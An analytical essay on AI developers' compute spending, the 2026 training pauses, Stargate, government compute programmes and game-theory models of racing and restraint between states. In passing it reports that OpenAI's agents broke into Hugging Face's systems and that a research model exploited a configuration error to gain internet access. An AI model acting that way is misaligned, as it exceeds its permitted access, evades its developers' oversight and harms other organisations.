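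Epoch AI can estimate how much compute a developer has more easily than it can estimate how the developer uses it. OpenAI disclosed that its computing drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling to convert the last figure into the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gives 1.64 million. Anthropic's total is less certain because it starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI gave investors an estimate of Anthropic's capacity.

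Estimates of how much compute serves customers and how much trains new models depend on spending figures. OpenAI and Anthropic account differently for sales through cloud companies, which affects their spending figures as well as their revenue. Anthropic pays for the computing behind these sales, while Microsoft paid for it in OpenAI's case. Epoch AI thinks this difference could change its estimates of the two companies' compute by 10 to 25 percent.

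### The pauses of 2026

If companies were building data centres mainly for a race in training, a lasting halt to training should lead them to build less. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later interrupted some of its training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had caused great cost and delays to research, but it later explained that the pause "did not halt all research".

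In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training in August. It also states in its prospectus that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

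The four largest spenders barely changed their plans. At the end of October they still expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely in 2027 unless the industry seriously slows AI development.

The two pauses were too small to show that the training race has little to do with capex. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that is for research, stopping all research compute for 25 days would idle $1.7 billion worth, and the pauses stopped less than that. That $1.7 billion is about 0.2 percent of the four companies' planned capex, and far less than the $20 billion width of their guidance range.

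The timing was also wrong for a test, because none of the four companies had to issue guidance while OpenAI's training was publicly on hold. They gave their July guidance before OpenAI announced its first pause, and OpenAI was training again by the end of October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart from a statement of 23 October, about a week before the last of the new forecasts.

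Several explanations would fit steady capex even after a longer pause:

- **Construction and contracts.** Most of the equipment arriving in late 2026 was already on order, and a company cannot easily abandon a half-built data centre. This explains the 2026 figure better than the plans for 2027. It does not explain new commitments either. Anthropic signed about $245 billion of minimum commitments, including leases, between the end of June and its filing in late October.
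- **Customers.** Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record capex was not buying enough compute to meet demand. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, as growing much faster than supply. A developer with customers waiting can use the chips that a pause frees to serve them.
- **Expected resumption.** OpenAI stopped training to fix particular security problems, and the servers it uses last for years. A cloud company planning a data centre for 2028 had little reason to change its mind over an interruption of a few weeks.
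- **Different companies.** OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Their pauses would reduce Amazon's or Microsoft's capex only if they led the developers to sign fewer contracts or left them unable to pay.

Safeguards also use compute. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it monitors. A more careful developer may therefore need more servers to do the same amount of research.

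A year-long pause would help separate these explanations. By then cloud companies would have to decide on new orders, and rents for AI servers would show whether customers wanted the freed capacity. If rents held up and Amazon kept ordering, demand for inference would be the better explanation.

The pauses are better evidence about the developers than about the hyperscalers. OpenAI twice stopped important training without a binding promise that its rivals would do the same. The race, if there is one, was loose enough for a leading developer to give up a few weeks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown that it would accept a delay long enough to lose its position, and thezvi reads the prospectus as ruling out a unilateral slowdown by Anthropic.

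Developers' compute plans have continued to grow since October. Anthropic put its commitments to Google at $114.5 billion in its first public filing and about $121 billion in the amended version a week later. Its compute bill, calculated from its revenue figures, was about $5.6 billion in the second quarter and nearly $10 billion in the third, when it paused some training. The $5 billion of short-term computing could account for the whole increase if all of that spending fell in the third quarter. In November Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

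### A contract that grew

The buildout might also put pressure on developers, because a developer that has promised to pay for years of computing needs revenue to match. One of Anthropic's agreements is unusually well documented because both sides described it to investors. Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026, according to SpaceX's May prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Payments for the 35 months from July 2026 would total about $44 billion, but either party could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

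By October, new and amended agreements had raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, probably in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That would be 55 percent of its average monthly revenue in the third quarter. Tom's Hardware adds that the initial periods now end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would owe at most about $22 billion for December 2026 through June 2027, so most of the $120.5 billion is not a fixed obligation.

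If Anthropic cancelled the agreement in order to slow down, it might speed up a rival. SpaceXAI also trains its own models, and SpaceX told investors that it could use the machines covered by the agreement to train them.

Anthropic's agreement with Amazon is much harder to leave. Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, an average of $11 billion a year, whether or not it uses the computing. It can end the agreement only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to correct it.

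### Whether fixed payments make it harder to wait

A fixed payment for computing does not by itself give a developer a reason to release a model sooner. Suppose a new model would add $4 billion a month in revenue, and the developer's safety staff want three more months of tests. Waiting would cost the developer $12 billion in revenue, whether it owes $4 billion or $8 billion a month for computing. It has to pay that bill whether it releases the model now or waits, so the bill should not affect the decision.

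That changes if the developer might run out of money. Suppose it has $10 billion in the bank and can't borrow more. If it owes $4 billion a month, it loses $1 billion a month while it delays the release, so it can wait ten months. If it owes $8 billion a month, it loses $5 billion a month and runs out of money after two months, so it can't afford the three-month delay needed to finish the tests. Releasing the model immediately would cut its losses to $1 billion a month.

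Anthropic acknowledges the financial part of this risk. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could strain its cash and make defaults more likely. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many of its customers can cut their spending at any time. Anthropic also told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new releases to stay competitive.

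The company held about $132 billion in cash at the end of September, before its public offering, and about $70 billion of its commitments fall due within 12 months. At that rate, its cash alone could cover the commitments for nearly two years, although it also has staff and other costs to pay. The bills will grow as suppliers deliver more capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will eventually cost $103 billion a year on average.

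The capacity could also add pressure to release models faster, even if a developer isn't short of cash. A developer with more servers can sell more of a new model each month, so it loses more revenue for each month of delay. This effect is weaker while customers are waiting for access to existing models, because the servers can earn revenue by running those. Public shareholders might also push for faster releases, but Anthropic's founders will keep 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters.

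It remains conjecture that any developer has released a model early to cover its computing bills. The events of 2026 are weak evidence against it, since OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training despite enormous commitments. But investors were still eager to finance them then, and delaying training is different from holding back a finished model that could earn revenue immediately. The pressure to release early would be greater if growth stalled as the larger payments began. OpenAI would probably face that pressure before Anthropic, because OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue.

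## Stargate and government compute programmes

On 21 January 2025 President Donald Trump stood next to Sam Altman at the White House and announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, he called it "the largest AI infrastructure project by far in history" and promised that his administration would urgently support it. But the money was private, with the first equity to come from OpenAI, Oracle and two investment companies, SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi. The partners said they would begin spending $100 billion immediately.

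Elon Musk, who runs a competing developer, replied that the partners did not have the money. Altman denied it. Different companies have financed Stargate site by site, rather than from a single $500 billion fund. Crusoe, which developed the first campus, announced in May 2025 that it and its partners had raised $15 billion for the site. Oracle carries more than $100 billion of debt to fund its Stargate commitments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, but for its whole business. Adding these sums would not give the amount secured for Stargate, because OpenAI also has to pay staff and other suppliers, and some of its money goes to Oracle as rent.

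### Seven sites, one of them running

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes the seven American sites as they stood in April.

| Site | Planned capacity, gigawatts | Owner of the hardware | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Oracle | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Oracle | End of 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Oracle | End of 2028 |
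| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | SoftBank | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Oracle | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Oracle | End of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | SoftBank | Unknown |

Abilene is the only Stargate site known to be running. Oracle told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings there, with 618 megawatts of capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two were running by 1 November, which would bring the site to 824 megawatts and about a million H100-equivalents. Oracle has given no date for those two buildings.

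The 824 megawatts and the 1.2 gigawatts in the table both describe the completed Abilene campus. The smaller figure covers only the computing equipment, while the larger one includes cooling and everything else. Stargate therefore had between 0.9 and 1.2 gigawatts of total power running in November 2026, out of more than 9 planned. Epoch AI puts the cost of the completed campus at $31.2 billion, about 6 percent of the $500 billion.

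That is a small part of the plan after 22 of its 48 months, but large data centres take years to build, and most of the sites were always due to open late in that period. Epoch AI, for example, expects the tenth and last building at Shackelford County to start running in November 2028 and the whole site to cost $53 billion. Two sites outside Stargate are already larger than Abilene. By Epoch AI's count, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment, and the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037.

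The Abilene project is also older than Stargate. Work on the land began in May 2024, and Crusoe applied for a permit to build a gas power plant there five months before Stargate was announced at the White House. So the announcement included a project that was already under construction and would probably have gone ahead anyway.

### Paying for speed

Crusoe wanted its own power plant because connecting to the grid had become slow. In Northern Virginia, the wait had grown from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview. At least three of the seven sites will use their own gas plants, which Epoch AI expects to save time and raise costs. Paying extra to open earlier could be a sign of racing, or of customers already waiting.

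The power plants have not always sped up the projects. Cleanview found in June that Stargate's sites were taking longer and costing more than competitors' data centres. The first permit for the power plant in Shackelford County covered less than half of what the campus needs. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the state approved a larger permit, for 2.6 gigawatts, only in November 2026, after a two-month pause in such permits. The state's governor-elect had promised during her campaign to pause all data-centre permits until new rules were in place.

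### Changes of plan and the move to renting

OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but dropped the plan in March 2026, after financing negotiations failed and winter weather knocked out cooling equipment. Tom's Hardware also cites a report that the extra power was still about a year away. By then Nvidia would be selling its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, and OpenAI would have been paying for new buildings full of older chips. OpenAI chose to wait, as David Cahn expected a monopolist to do, even though its rivals were still building.

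Microsoft then agreed with Crusoe to take 900 megawatts next door, just as Google and Meta had taken over projects Microsoft abandoned a year earlier. When a company gives up a site, total construction does not necessarily fall.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, from April 2026, reports OpenAI's claim to have reached its 2029 goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States. OpenAI was counting contracted capacity, including 3 gigawatts signed in the previous 90 days, 2 of them from Amazon. Stargate had well under 1 gigawatt running. The article also reports that OpenAI paused a project in Britain because of high energy costs and dropped one in Norway.

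The partners presented Stargate as a new company that would invest in infrastructure for OpenAI, but in practice OpenAI rents the infrastructure. Oracle and SoftBank own or will own the hardware, and developers such as Crusoe and Vantage construct the buildings. In August OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank subsidiary (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That lease covers more capacity than the seven sites in the table combined. Renting spares OpenAI the cost of construction, but it moves the risk to companies that need OpenAI's rent to repay their own lenders.

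### $600 billion, $750 billion, $856 billion

OpenAI has both raised and lowered its forecasts of its total compute spending. The table lists them in the order OpenAI made them, as far as the reports show.

| Forecast | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Developing 30 gigawatts |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Compute through 2030 |
| July 2026 | About $750 billion | Computing power through 2030, after new cloud contracts |
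| July 2026, in a presentation | About $856 billion | Compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |

The first two figures come from The Business Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around US$600 billion through 2030*. The third comes from Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*, and the *Financial Times* found it in a presentation that OpenAI had prepared for a computing deal.

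Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that part of the 43 percent rise between February and July may come from definitions, because the $856 billion figure includes infrastructure and the $600 billion one may not. The $750 billion and $856 billion figures both date from July, so the difference between them probably reflects what OpenAI counted more than any new decision. The rise from $600 billion to $750 billion is better evidence of a larger plan, since Mint's source attributes it to new contracts. The spending has caused tension between Altman and his finance chief, Sarah Friar.

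OpenAI's forecast for 2030 revenue rose too, from more than $280 billion to $350 billion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that the July plan forecast revenue of $840 billion over the five years and other spending of $262 billion on top of the $856 billion. That leaves a shortfall of $278 billion, down from the $305 billion forecast in May. Even on these forecasts, OpenAI cannot pay for its computing without new money from investors.

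The plan implies far more computing than Stargate has running. Under the payback condition used earlier, a gigawatt with servers that last six years has to earn its owner roughly $9.5 billion a year. At that price, $856 billion would rent an average of about 18 gigawatts for five years. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so most of the spending would have to come late in the period, and later spending is the easiest for OpenAI to revise.

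### Why a company might announce more than it builds

An honest company may announce more than it expects to finish. Suppose OpenAI needs six gigawatts by 2029, and each site it plans has a 60 percent chance of getting its power and permits in time. It would have to plan ten gigawatts to end up with six on average, and would expect to drop the other four. The dropped sites in Texas and Norway could be losses of this kind.

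Announcing a large project can also help to fund it. A developer such as Crusoe needs a tenant before banks will lend to it, and OpenAI needs a credible supply of computing before investors will accept its revenue forecasts. If each will join only once the others have, a public commitment by all of them at once could get the project started. Announcing it at the White House adds the hope of faster permits.

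Suppliers are a third audience for these announcements. Makers of the most efficient gas turbines had waiting lists of up to seven years and did not want to expand much, having lost money in an earlier boom. A customer that announces a huge programme may get a better place in the queue or persuade a chipmaker to add capacity. Mint describes OpenAI as racing to secure computing capacity, which fits this motive.

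OpenAI might also hope to discourage rivals from building. Suppose a rival would gain $8 billion from a new data centre if OpenAI built little, and lose $4 billion if OpenAI built everything it had announced. The rival should stay out only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that OpenAI will carry out the whole plan. OpenAI can announce a plan without committing money to it, so a sensible rival would look for signed contracts and turbine orders. An announcement can backfire, because a rival that fears losing its customers may build faster. There is no public evidence that OpenAI announced Stargate to deter anyone.

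Announcements are therefore a poor guide to capacity. They also overlap. Amazon's 2 gigawatts count towards OpenAI's goal, while the money to build them appears in Amazon's capex. Part of Stargate's $500 billion is Oracle's capex, and OpenAI will repay some of it out of the $856 billion. Adding these totals would count the same servers two or three times.

Satellite images are better evidence, but they also have limits. In mid-April Epoch AI estimated that four buildings at Abilene were running. A few days later Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational there, the capacity of two buildings. Epoch AI now dates the start of the other two to late May.

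Announcements still matter to whether there is a race, because companies respond to what they expect their rivals to build. If OpenAI announced ten gigawatts of capacity that it never intended to finish, and Google's managers believed it, Google might actually spend more on its own capacity.

### What governments have committed

Stargate is a private project that the US government has endorsed. Governments also have their own compute programmes, and the next table describes the main ones as officials announced them in or before 2025. Several have probably changed since. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. A dash means the announcements gave no comparable figure.

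| Programme | Public money | Capacity planned | Running by the end of 2025 | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Energy Department supercomputers and the Genesis Mission | No single total; companies share the cost | 110,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory | Three exascale supercomputers | Faster scientific discovery, national security, American dominance in AI |
| China: Eastern Data, Western Computing | 43.5 billion yuan of direct investment by mid-2024, perhaps not all public | 300 exaflops nationwide by 2025 | 246 exaflops nationwide in mid-2024 | Move data processing to regions with cheap, clean power; support the digital economy |
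| European Union: AI gigafactories | €20 billion fund, to be combined with private money | Four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | None | Train very large models in Europe |
| United Kingdom: AI Research Resource | £1 billion | Twentyfold increase by 2030 | 5,448 chips in its largest machine, Isambard-AI | Computing for researchers and small companies |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | 103.7 billion rupees over five years, not all for computing | At least 10,000 chips | About 38,000 chips, owned by private providers | Cheap computing for start-ups and researchers; Indian models |
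| Japan: cloud subsidies of 2024 | About 72.5 billion yen | – | – | A secure domestic supply of AI computing |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain, a state-owned company | – | Up to 500 megawatts in five years | – | A less oil-dependent economy; a global centre for AI |
| United Arab Emirates: UAE–US AI campus | – | 5 gigawatts, including 1 for Stargate UAE | None; first 200 megawatts due in 2026 | A regional centre for AI, in partnership with the United States |

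The Chinese figures cover the whole country, including private data centres, so they do not measure what the programme itself built. The two Gulf states invest largely through sovereign funds and state-owned companies, which makes it hard to separate public money from commercial investment.

The five programmes with a stated sum add up to roughly $32 billion, spread over several years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend that much in about 16 days. Governments have put more into chip factories. The United States set aside $39 billion in grants for them in 2022, China created a third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan in 2024, and Japan promised more than 10 trillion yen for chips and AI up to its 2030 financial year. Together these come to about $150 billion, a fifth of what the four companies expect to spend in 2026.

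The government programmes also have fewer chips than Stargate. Each building at Stargate's Abilene campus holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and it would take four European gigafactories to match the whole campus. Isambard-AI has about half a percent of Abilene's computing power.

A government that spends little on compute may still want to race. The US government can issue permits quickly, open federal land to data centres and restrict exports at little cost. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that about half of the world's data-centre capacity is already in the United States and much of the rest is in China. An American president who wants to stay ahead may see no need to pay for data centres that companies such as Amazon are building anyway.

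### Are the states racing?

A government that is racing would probably compare itself with a particular rival, change its plans when the rival did, and buy machines that can train the most capable models. The programmes differ on all three.

The White House called its AI strategy of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and the main rival is China. The American government's clearest response to China is the limits on chip exports that it introduced in October 2022 and later tightened. These limits slow China down rather than add to American capacity, so they would not show up in a comparison of compute budgets. They gave Beijing a strong reason to want its own chips, and China's third chip fund came after them, but it had already set up two such funds before 2022.

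The Chinese computing programme is a weaker sign of a race. The government approved its eight regional hubs in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT was released, mainly to use cheap power in the west of the country. The government may since have come to value the hubs for other reasons.

The timing of Europe's AI gigafactories suggests a response to Stargate but does not establish one. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced them three weeks after Stargate, and in the same speech she rejected the idea that Europe had already lost the race to the United States and China. But she was speaking at a summit in Paris whose date had been set long before, and the Commission was already funding smaller "AI factories". As with the companies, both governments may have been responding to the same advances in AI. The gigafactories are meant for training large models,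 though, which fits a race better than the other explanations do.

Britain published its computing plan eight days before the Stargate announcement, and India approved its own in March 2024, so neither plan was a response to Stargate. Both plans offer computing to people who could not otherwise afford it, such as university researchers, and the machines are too small for frontier training. Providing this access would be a reason for a government to buy computing even if every other country stopped.

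Industrial policy explains Saudi Arabia's programme better than an AI race does, since the kingdom wants new industries to replace oil. The Emirates plan the largest campus in the table, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the part called Stargate UAE. A state that hosts American companies' servers is seeking income, influence and perhaps protection, and is unlikely to be trying to beat the United States.

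Japan's government paid its subsidies under an economic-security law, mainly to keep essential services from depending entirely on foreign cloud companies. This is a response to other countries' strength, but it need not lead to a race, because the number of domestic servers a country needs to run its hospitals and ministries does not depend on how many data centres China builds.

The programmes are good evidence of rivalry between the United States and China, mostly in chips, and some evidence that the European Union wants to catch up. Industrial policy, domestic control or research access explains the other five programmes at least as well as a race does.

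### When two states would hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, models when two countries would restrain themselves. Each chooses between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI. That country receives a benefit A, and the other receives B, which includes what it gains by adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

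A country whose rival keeps to the baseline gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected benefits by accelerating, and it pays c. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

If the left side is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the left side is 16.

| Expected payoff to a country | Danger costs 10 | Danger costs 20 |
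|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 56 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |
| It restrains alone | 34 | 24 |

A country gains 6 by breaking away from mutual restraint if the danger lowers its payoff by 10, but loses 4 if the danger lowers it by 20. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 40 by accelerating too and only 24 by holding back. As in Tan's model, once the rival accelerates, the danger is the same whichever option the country chooses, so it doesn't affect the choice. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries that fear AGI enough could cooperate, but only if each can verify what the other is doing.

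They also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p and both countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let C be a country's interim income when both restrain, and F its income when it accelerates alone. If each country has to choose one pace for good, restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) · [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

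With the danger at 10, the bracket equals 6, so C has to be larger than F, meaning the slower pace has to earn more until AGI arrives. That seems unlikely while customers are waiting for more computing power. If F is larger, restraint makes sense only if the danger outweighs both the advantage of being first and the lost income.

Restraint is easier if countries can punish each other. Suppose two countries agree to hold back, and if either breaks the agreement, both accelerate forever. AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, and a country earns 3 a year when both restrain, 4 when it accelerates alone and 2 when both accelerate. With the danger at 10, keeping the agreement is worth 87 and breaking it about 71, so a country does better by keeping it, though it would have accelerated in the fixed version. The agreement still depends on each country noticing when the other breaks it.

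### A moratorium out of self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that pausing work on superintelligence could serve a state's own interests. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call in 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

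In the model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage over the loser. A state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, in which case both states lose C. A state that wins after pausing runs no such risk. The variable σ stands for uncertainty about the technology. When σ is large, luck matters more and a state gains less by racing.

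For two states with equal capabilities, pausing is the best reply to a pause when

C ≥ (W/0.3)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1.

A second formula gives the higher cost at which a state should pause even if its rival races. The results below come from applying both formulas to equal states.

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Both pausing is stable above C = | Pausing is best whatever the rival does above C = |
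|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a state will race if it considers a catastrophe less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, it will pause if it trusts its rival to pause too. Above 8.9, it will pause whether or not it trusts its rival, and a moratorium would need no treaty. Someone who thinks loss of control could mean human extinction may well put the ratio above 8.9.

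When the model sets the harm from a catastrophe at 2, a frontrunner with an 88 percent chance of winning pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard races anyway, because it has little hope of winning otherwise. Roussel and colleagues call this case Subversion. A leader's restraint can therefore be rational and still fail to stop the race.

The result depends a good deal on the assumption that a pause removes all danger. In the model, a state that pauses can still develop superintelligence later and win, with perfect safety. Pausing would be worth less if safety research made little progress in the meantime. If the risk from racing were 5 percent instead of 15 percent, the threshold in the first row would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

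Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, a 2023 US executive order and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. These show growing concern, but not that any government puts the cost above the threshold. Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, the day before he announced Stargate. Roussel and colleagues themselves think competition still dominates and there is limited room for a moratorium.

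### Do the programmes fit either model?

Both models describe two states that could each finish first. Among the eight programmes, that description fits those of the United States and China. India and Britain, with a few tens of thousands of public chips at most, would have little chance of winning however fast they went, so under either model they have no reason to race.

Even for the two leading states, the data cannot show which case applies. In the RAND model, it is an equilibrium for both to accelerate whether the harm from the danger is set at 10 or 20. In the moratorium model, it is stable for both to race whenever C is below the higher threshold. An observer who sees Washington and Beijing speeding up therefore learns little about whether they would stop together, because that depends on how they value being first and how much they fear a catastrophe, which cannot be inferred from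 compute budgets.

The models also assume that states decide how fast AI develops. In the United States, companies make most of those decisions with private money. The government could restrain them, but their spending does not directly measure what the government wants.

Some public computing might make restraint easier. In the RAND model, a country with enough servers to use AI that others have developed would get a larger B. If B rose from 20 to 60 in the earlier example, the expected benefit of accelerating alone would fall from 16 to 8. A harm of 10 would then be enough to make mutual restraint stable. Programmes that help hospitals, start-ups and universities use AI could have this effect. A European gigafactory could make restraint easier or harder, since a government could use its machines to run other people's models or to train its own.
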